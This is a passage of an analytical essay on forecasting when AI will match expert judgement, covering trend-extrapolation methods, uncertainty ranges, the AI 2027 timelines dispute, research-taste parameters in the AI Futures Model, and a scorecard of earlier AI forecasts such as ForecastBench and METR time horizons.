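| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 79.4% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics alone produced 71% of the improvement on Arena-Hard that training on open-ended requests did, and 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval. But more checkable training didn't close the gap. Another model, trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard and 30.3% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the model trained on mathematics. Training on open-ended requests improved performance in mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did.

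The early gains may be large partly because the original model had only been through pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning would teach it to give usable answers. If so, models that have already had reinforcement learning would gain less from further training on mathematics. The main results held for a model twice the size. A different judge model ranked the three versions it compared in much the same way but gave them all lower scores. Both judges were models, and no experts checked their verdicts.

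Given this pattern, a forecaster who only had data from the early period would see scores on checkable and open-ended tasks rise together, and could easily make the mistake of assuming that they always will. In WorldPM, larger models improved at spotting wrong answers but much less at predicting preferences, which also fits the view that carry-over is limited. METR's staff did see some improvement on judgement tasks within a year, but companies train their models on many kinds of feedback, so this can't show which kind was responsible.

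Another reason for doubt is that reasoning, the skill that checkable tasks train most directly, doesn't always help with judging. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse at placing articles when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered directly (32.3%). *LitBench* (2025), which also uses Reddit votes on stories, found that adding step-by-step reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy to 72%. The reasoning judges in *Beyond Correctness* and in Raychev and colleagues' study were more accurate, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the judge's training.

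Developers can combine the two kinds of training. When Yin and colleagues trained their model on mathematics first and open-ended requests afterwards, it reached 83.2% on the mathematics test and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, higher than with either kind of training alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a similar benefit from mixing checkable and rubric rewards. Progress in judgement may therefore come in jumps as developers obtain good labels for one field after another, and a smooth line through general benchmarks would not predict when those jumps happen.

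Neither Huan and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues asked their models to judge anyone else's work, so their experiments don't settle whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement. A direct test would take little computing time, because each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the smaller model took less than four hours. Researchers could save copies of a model at several points during training on mathematics and have each copy rank pairs of proposals that experts have already ranked. If agreement with the experts kept rising along with the mathematics scores, that would be good evidence for the by-product view. If agreement rose at first but stopped well below the agreement ceiling, forecasters would have to base their predicted dates on the supply of labels instead.

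## How a trend is turned into a date

No field yet has a series of scores comparing several generations of models with experts at judging the same kind of work. Even with that data, a forecaster would have to choose which curve to extend, what score counts as expert level and how wide a range of error to use. Each choice can move the predicted date by months or years.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are made up. Every six months, researchers test the best available judge model on 200 pairs of papers and count how often it picks the better one. The best model's accuracy is 62% in the first test, then 66%, 70% and 74%. Experts score 80%.

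The model gains 4 points every half-year and has 6 to go, so a straight line reaches 80% nine months after the last test. But accuracy can't follow a straight line for long. This one was at 50%, the score for guessing, only 18 months before the first test, and it passes 100% about three years after the last. Forecasters can avoid impossible scores above 100% by drawing the line on a log-odds scale:

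log odds = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

An accuracy of 50% has log odds of 0, 74% has 1.05 and 80% has 1.39. Equal steps on this scale add fewer percentage points as accuracy nears 100%. The best-fitting straight line through the four scores rises by 0.185 every half-year and reaches 1.04 at the last test. It has to rise another 0.35 to match the experts' 1.39, which takes about eleven months.

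The log-odds scale still treats 0% and 100% as the natural limits. In a choice between two papers, the lower limit is really 50%, and noise in the labels puts the upper limit, the agreement ceiling, somewhere below 100%. S-curves with different ceilings give very different dates:

| Curve | Months from the last test to 80% |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 9 |
| Straight line in log odds | 11 |
| S-curve from 50% to 100% | 8 |
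| S-curve from 50% to 85% | 13 |
| S-curve from 50% to 81% | 24 |
| S-curve from 50% to 79% | Never |

All six curves pass within half a point of all four scores, so the scores give no reason to prefer any of them.

Experts can score 80% even when the ceiling is 79% if they judged easier pairs, or if they share a bias with the people who supplied the labels and so match those labels more often than a judge of true quality would. They can also do so by luck, since experts whose real rate is 78% would score 80% or more on 200 pairs about a quarter of the time. In that case, the forecaster would be waiting for the model to reach a score that neither the model nor the experts could sustain.

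### The range around the date

Each of the four scores comes from a sample of pairs, and its standard error is

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of pairs)

or about 3.3 percentage points. With four evenly spaced tests, the slope has a standard error of 3.3 ÷ √5, or about 1.5 points per half-year. A 95% range for the slope therefore runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points per half-year. At those rates, the remaining 6 points take between 5 and 33 months.

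Even this range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the last score of 74% were exact. If both the height and the slope of the line can vary, the 95% range runs from less than a month to almost five years. If the experts' score of 80% is also based on 200 pairs, the model may already have caught up with them.

Researchers could narrow the range in several ways. These figures go back to treating the last score as exact:

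| Design | 95% range for the date |
|---|---|
| Four models, 200 new pairs each | 5 to 33 months |
| Eight models over the same 18 months, 200 new pairs each | 6 to 22 months |
| Four models, the same 200 pairs each time | 6 to 18 months |
| Four models, 2,000 new pairs each | 7 to 12 months |

Testing every model on the same pairs helps because an unusually easy set raises every model's score, which shifts the whole line up without tilting it. The table assumes that any two models' errors correlate at 0.5. Experts need to judge the same pairs too, so that an easy set also raises their scores. The risk is that the pairs leak into the training data of later models, which would inflate those models' scores and make the line too steep.

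Adding models also shows how far real scores scatter around the trend. The made-up scores fall exactly on a line, but real scores with errors of 3.3 points almost never would. Scores for models from different companies would scatter more, because the models are trained differently.

Even with two thousand pairs, the tests would not show whether the ceiling is 81% or 100%. The curves for those two ceilings differ by less than half a point over the period of the tests, and each score would have an error of about one point. Researchers would have to estimate the ceiling separately.

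Real data on quality judgement are limited. The TASTE test by Baig and colleagues has 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of them, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, so there is no clear trend to extend.

The expert bar is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time, but the figure is 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. At the made-up rate of 4 points per half-year, using the higher bar makes the date nine months later.

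Both figures also depend on which pairs of proposals the benchmark kept. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and 68% afterwards when they felt strongly confident. Agreement reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. Filtering pairs this way is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but an AI that matches experts on these pairs may still not match them on close calls.

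### Human thresholds on a benchmark scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's projection, in which models reach the level of top human performers by October 2027, uses a straight line. The lab took the scale of Ho and colleagues and entered groups of people as though they were models, using human scores from earlier studies:

| Group | Position on the scale | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 2.26 lower |
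| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 1.27 lower |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 0.27 lower |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 0.16 higher |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 1.72 higher |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The lab extended a line through the three best models at each date until it reached the group above.

Most groups' thresholds are based on only two to four human scores. The threshold for top performers is based on two, and neither measures how well a person judges the quality of work. One is a top player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from pictures. The other is 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's score covers problems of all difficulty levels, but the lab used it only for the hardest level.

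The entry closest to judgement, PRBench's finance questions, has a different problem because it compares percentages for two different abilities. The lab gave the committee of experts 79.6%, which is how often experts agreed with one another. A model's score measures how well it answers the questions. Putting the two on one scale doesn't show whether the model or the committee is better at either task.

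The lab also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense that people find easy and AI has found hard. When it included them, average humans ranked above domain experts, because average humans had mostly taken those tests. Leaving them out is reasonable for a forecast about technical skill. But because the lab kept the benchmarks whose difficulty is roughly the same for humans and AI, the tidy ranking is weak evidence that a single scale fits both.

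The date is also sensitive to the slope. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 1.72 units below the top performers. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, models would reach that level in about September 2028, six months after the lab's 95% interval ends. The October 2027 date requires growth of about 0.8 units a year. Later evidence of acceleration makes this faster rate plausible, but fitting the line to a longer period would have given a later date.

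An error in the human threshold could matter just as much. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a person who scores 95% instead of 90% moves up the scale by 0.75 units. If the threshold were based on that score alone, the date would move by almost a year, more than the ten months the whole interval covers.

### Counting in standard deviations of expert skill

Another way to set the bar is to measure where a model falls within the range of experts. A forum comment on Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* did this with a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments, which reports the share of expert virologists each model beats. The commenter assumed that expert skill follows a bell curve and converted each share into standard deviations (SD) from the average expert:

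| Model | Date | Accuracy | Experts beaten | SD from the average expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | June 2023 | 16.8% | 43% | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61% | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% | 0.67 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89% | 1.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | 1.55 |

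A straight line through the last column rises by 0.90 SD a year. The commenter concluded that a model as good as a virologist 6 SD above the average should arrive around 2030.

The six points are scattered enough around the line that its slope could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.3 SD a year. Even if the line's height in April 2025 is exactly right, it could reach 6 SD any time from late 2028 to early 2034.

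Changing the threshold moves the date more. The trend line reaches the level of the average expert in autumn 2023 and the level of the best expert in a hundred around May 2026. The 2030 date uses a threshold six SD above the average, which corresponds to about one person in a billion. There are far fewer than a billion virologists, so that date depends on extending the bell curve well past any expert who could have taken the test.

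The scale is also unevenly spaced. Between the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, but position on the scale rose by 0.56 SD. Between o1 and o3, accuracy rose by 8.4 points and position by 0.32 SD. The first jump in position is large because many of the experts scored in that narrow band of accuracy.

The virology questions have an answer key, so this trend is for a task whose answers can be checked. The method could also work for quality judgement, and it would show whether a model had passed the average expert or the best ones. But researchers would need dozens of experts to judge the same items to measure how much better some are than others, so studies with two or three raters are too small.

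### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

In April 2025 a group of forecasters released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. To support the scenario's dates, they estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method extended METR's time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

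They gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a series with a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, whatever length it started from and whatever length counts as the bar. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, put the bar at tasks that take a person ten years, which is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months. On the accelerating curve it takes 37. (The published dates were earlier still, because the calculation also had AI speeding up its own development.)

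In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the calculation. It mainly criticized the accelerating curve, which titotal thought had little support in data or theory. The forecasters had assumed the 10% reduction and given it no range of uncertainty, although it was one of the most important numbers in the calculation. A Reddit user tested the calculation by lowering the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

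titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The fits were almost equally good. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

Running the calculation backwards exposed another fault. It implied that help from AI had made AI research about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately estimated a speedup of 3% to 30%.

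*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* concedes that the backwards result came mostly from a bug in the code. Fixing it moved the median date back by nine months. Correcting all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, raised, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

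The reply also agrees that many different curves fit the data. But it defends the accelerating curve and argues that the original 45% weight on it was too low. One reason, which METR has also given, is that steady doubling never reaches the infinite time horizon of an AI that beats people at everything. Another is that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes few new skills, since both depend mainly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes.

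titotal doubts that an infinite time horizon makes sense, because it would mean finishing tasks that take a person forever. A reader answered that the AI would get proportionally more time as well. This exchange leaves the more important question open. Even if growth must outpace steady doubling eventually, that doesn't show that it has already begun to, or that each doubling should take 10% less time instead of 2%. A forecast for the next few years depends on exactly those details.

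The forecasters' broader defence is that people have to act on some view of the future, and that an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, is already guessing when AI will be able to do legal work. This is a good reason to build and publish such models, but a weaker reason to trust their error ranges, because simulations that vary the inputs can't show the effect of a bug or a badly chosen curve. Corrections to AI 2027, for example, moved its median by 27 months.

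The team's later work is more careful, but its predicted dates still depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced a replacement, the AI Futures Model. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, switching from accelerating to steady doubling delays the predicted date for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the one parameter controlling the acceleration could move its predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

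### A separate parameter for research taste

The AI Futures Model treats research taste as a skill separate from coding and defines it as being good at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. This is broader than judging quality, but it includes choosing which of several ideas is worth pursuing.

The model measures taste by how much progress a researcher gets from each experiment. It gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand, who is 3.1 SD above the median, a taste of 3.7. Between and beyond these points,

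taste = 3.7^(z ÷ 3.1)

where z is the number of SD above the median. A researcher in the top tenth (z = 1.28) has a taste of about 1.7. At 9 SD the formula gives about 45, but no researcher has ever been near that level, so nobody can check it. Within the human range, the only direct evidence for this shape is a survey with 12 respondents.

An AI's position on the same scale rises with effective compute:

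z = slope × log(effective compute) + constant

The constant reflects an estimate of how much taste AI will have when it can first automate all coding. As z rises, the AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, which raises the company's average taste. Better taste makes the company's experiments more productive, which leads to more efficient algorithms. More efficient algorithms raise effective compute, which raises z again.

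In the model, a "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI whose taste matches that of the top human researcher, with coding already automated. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this was 2031, a year after his median for automated coding. Of the model's milestones, this is the closest to AI matching expert judgement in AI research.

The slope largely determines how long the second step takes. In December 2025, the forecasters set it by looking at how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, much as the virology calculation did for one measure. This assumes that taste will improve about as fast as those skills did. If it improves more slowly, the superhuman researcher will arrive later than forecast, even if the rest of the model is right.

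The forecasters updated the model twice in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, citing METR's new task suite and results for new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It was a judgement call, and a reader who sees only the new date could mistake its effect for evidence of faster progress.

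By August, the forecasters preferred a different measure for coding, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers work at 2 times their unaided speed, that the gain (speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated at 20 times. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

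This bar is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting point is uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The calculation gives 13 months to reach the bar if the starting point is 4 times, and 44 months if it is 1.04.

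Extrapolations of speed-up, time horizon and company revenue gave almost the same date, which Kokotajlo found striking. The agreement is less impressive because one person chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August update also changed the parameters for taste, after a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised the slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and the taste of the best researcher in a thousand from 3.7 to 4 times the median. Together, these changes make an AI's taste grow about 16% faster, in percentage terms, for the same growth in effective compute.

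That adjustment could matter a good deal after AI research is fully automatic. With Lifland's median settings in December, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. Putting the new values into the model's equations and leaving everything else unchanged cuts this to roughly 6%. If the figure fell below zero, each doubling would take less time than the last. Kokotajlo's slope was already 3, which would put his version below zero on the same assumptions.

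In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. On TASTE, which has no such answers, Baig and colleagues found that the same model scored near chance. TASTE is small, and models may do badly on it partly because they focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. Still, forecasters would get very different dates depending on which test they used to measure taste, and the August slope drew on the one with verifiable answers.

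METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not include taste as a separate skill. It treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding requires. In the model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, and the median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

In a model by METR's Thomas Kwa, the predicted date also depends heavily on how much automation is required. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes between a thousand and 240 million times more effective compute, depending on how steep the S-curve is. The inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa, who wrote the model up after about 15 hours of work, doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

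The date when AI reaches 99% automation also may not be the date when it matches expert judgement. In this model, AI never automates everything, and people do whatever remains. If choosing which projects to pursue is among the last tasks left, AI could pass the 99% mark while people still make those choices.

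## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress have now reached their dates, so we can compare them with what happened. We need to separate mechanical extrapolations from people's forecasts, because a person's bad forecast doesn't show that the trend line was bad. In a mechanical extrapolation, somebody picks a measure and a curve, then calculates the forecast from them. People often start from the same curve but adjust it for things they know or suspect, and some ignore it.

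The oldest forecasts below date from 2021, when the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, including MATH. The next year the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. A 2025 survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, collected forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their own scenario with what happened. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

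| Date | Method | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Trend line: time horizon doubles every seven months | 6 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Too low |
| October 2025 | Trend line: ForecastBench scores | Models match superforecasters in late 2026 | Several systems roughly level by July 2026 | Slightly late, but disputed |
| January 2026 | Trend line: ECI rises 15.5 points a year | 169 by end of 2026 | 174 in November | Too low |
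| 2021 | People: Steinhardt's forecasters | 52% on MATH by 2025 | 50.3% in 2022 | Too low |
| 2022 | People: superforecasters | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in 2025 | Too low |
| Late 2024 | People: survey median | RE-Bench, 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| Late 2024 | People: survey median | FrontierMath, 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Late 2024 | People: survey median | SWE-bench Verified, 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
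| Late 2024 | People: survey median | OSWorld, 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Late 2024 | People: survey median | Cybench, 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Late 2024 | People: survey median | AI company revenue, $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Late 2024 | People: survey median | 2% of Americans call technology the top problem | 0.6% | Too high |
| April 2025 | People: AI 2027 scenario | The scenario's pace for 2025 | 65% to 75% of that pace | Too high |
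| January 2026 | People: Cotra | 24-hour time horizon by end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November | Slightly low |
| March 2026 | People: Cotra | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November | Too high so far |

(The six-hour figure is what METR's original trend implies, not a prediction that METR published. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, FrontierMath of very hard mathematics, SWE-bench Verified of faults in real software, OSWorld of simple computer chores and Cybench of cybersecurity puzzles.)

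Nine of the 15 predictions were too low or too late, and four were too high. The low or late ones mostly came from people who had no trend to extend or didn't use one, and from trend lines with a constant rate while progress was speeding up. Both large overestimates of AI capability, in AI 2027 and Cotra's second forecast, came from people who expected faster growth than the recent trend.

### Trend lines

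In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves to smaller models' scores and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times the compute. His predictions missed by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of hard tasks, and by about 18 for single tasks. The single-task error is more relevant to a forecast that AI will soon judge research proposals as well as experts do, because that is a single task.

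Trend lines over time also depend on how much of the past the forecaster uses. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, METR put its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019, takes that to about 16 hours a year later. Doubling every 4.3 months, the rate since 2023, takes it to 33. METR's figure for November 2026 is between the two, so a forecaster could have been too low or too high while following the same data faithfully. (The sigmoid described earlier, which levelled off at a few hours, did worse than either.)

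In January 2026, the best model scored 154 on the ECI, and the record had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Planned Obsolescence gave a median forecast of 169 for December. The record reached 174 by November, a gain of 20 points in ten months. Epoch AI changed how it fits the index during the year, which may account for some of the difference, but the faster rise is consistent with the other signs of acceleration.

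Trend lines look better when compared with arguments for abandoning them. In early 2025 there was a reasonable case that companies would scale up reinforcement learning so much that progress would jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls that this might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about 137 minutes, so the eight-hour figure was too high by a factor of 3.5. METR's trend line, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, gives about 80 minutes for August when started from 50 minutes in March, which was too low by a factor of 1.7.

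### What people predicted

The 2021 forecasters had very little to extrapolate from, because the MATH benchmark was new and the best model scored about 7%. They predicted 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought bold, but a Google model reached 50.3% in 2022. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes progress as much faster than predicted. Of the four benchmarks in the exercise, only the one for robustness, which is how well a model copes with inputs altered to fool it, fell short of the forecast.

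Forecasts made after that jump were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted AI scores a year later on MATH and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, giving a probability for every possible score. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so Steinhardt had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Neither result was a surprise, but two results are too few to show that a forecaster's ranges are the right width.

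Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament forecast AI progress poorly. FRI later reviewed four questions about AI benchmarks and found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for AI experts. Even the experts gave only 8.6% to the Mathematical Olympiad outcome. Superforecasters may have done worse because they tend to start from the usual slow pace of change, which works well for forecasting elections and wars.

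Respondents to the survey for 2025 had a very different outlook. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were good, though Epoch AI's conclusion that they were mostly right is a little generous. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%. It has since corrected the result to 72.6%, which raises the error from 6 points to nearly 13.

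The reasons people gave help explain the misses. On Cybench, some judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the scores, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, people argued that companies train specifically for the test and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Both arguments were sensible, but progress stalled near 81%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions were the cause, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model it had tested.

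Forecasts of real-world effects were worse. The median revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's growth rate to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Forecasters also expected public concern about technology to rise far more than it did.

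Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but these forecasts don't show the accuracy the same people had on benchmarks.

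Forecasters can also overrate AI's test scores and underrate its usefulness. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's forecasts for 2025 overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath and put revenue at only about $17 billion, which was too low. Cotra still came third of the 421 forecasters.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than the survey did. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%. The figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories, which they prefer, gives 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%.

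Nine months after that grading, the same group calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that the AI-driven speed-up in AI progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and on METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although in August Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

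Both assessments can be right, since the first concerns benchmark scores and similar measures in 2025 and the second concerns the speed of research in late 2026. But the second depends heavily on METR's estimate. That one uncertain measurement moved the forecast by more than a year, so the forecast could easily move back.

### Cotra's time-horizon forecast

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra mostly extrapolated from the trend since 2019, in which horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. That trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure because recent growth might be faster. About a dozen METR staff gave similar answers in an informal poll. On average, they gave a 68% chance of passing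 16 hours and a 29% chance of passing 32.

Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra thought it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours.

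The 12-hour estimate was a weak basis for such a large change. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end was barely above the figure for Opus 4.5. METR estimated that only 19 tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably, so the suite had limited ability to distinguish between strong models. Cotra knew this and said not to take the number literally. Another reason for the revision was that agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, but these projects were unusually well specified.

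Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours in November. If that figure is taken at face value, the January forecast was three hours too low and the March forecast was too high by a factor of nearly four. Six weeks of the year remained, but a doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the horizon to only about 35 hours by the end of the year.

| | Forecast for end of 2026 | Compared with 27 hours in November |
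|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | Somewhat under 20 hours | Too low |
| January forecast | 24 hours (15 to 40) | Slightly low, well inside the range |
| March forecast | Over 100 hours | Too high by a factor of almost four |

The comparison is inexact because METR measured the 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. It could hardly have measured so high a figure on the old suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned from May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If human completion times contain the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested, the true figure could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

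We therefore can't tell whether the January forecast was slightly low or too high. The March forecast was probably too high, since even 62 hours is well short of 100, unless the new tasks are also much harder than old ones of the same length. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, close to the 3.6 months METR later measured. The starting point may have caused more of the error. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours, which the interval allows, the same growth leads to only 50 hours.

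Cotra also questioned whether time horizons would stay meaningful for tasks this long. A company can split a project that would take one person a year among several people, though it can't usefully split an hour of debugging. An agent that reliably did week-long tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in skill. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a long project cleanly is hard and requires understanding the whole project.

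In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten other predictions that Cotra had made in January, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. Games were somewhat ahead, with Claude models finishing two Pokémon games. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule. Nobody had documented an agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and Cotra thought agents clearly could not organise a 100-guest wedding because their reliability and judgement were weak.

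Overall, Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which Planned Obsolescence acknowledges also makes them easier for AI. Progress was fastest in the area with the most reliable automatic checks. Two language models helped with the scoring, and one counted a video milestone as met until Cotra asked for specific examples.

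### ForecastBench

FRI's ForecastBench offers the closest thing to a dated forecast about judgement that can be compared with a result. It asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events and compares their Brier scores with those of superforecasters. About half the questions ask for forecasts based on data series such as share prices and interest rates. The rest come from prediction platforms and markets, and more often concern one-off events.

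In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation showed them matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems had scores that could not be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. If we accept these results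 as parity, it came a few months earlier than the trend line projected, well within the projection's interval.

Failing to find a difference between the AI systems and the superforecasters doesn't show that they are equally good. If the Google DeepMind and xAI systems were as good as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the measured one would appear about 15% of the time. That is weak evidence of a gap, but hardly evidence that there is none. For Cassi AI the figure is 41%, which makes a more convincing case for equality.

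FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI systems' answers to newer questions, a method it says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this makes the parity claim misleading. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but several of its objections are sound. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, but the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Research has found that teams do better than individuals.

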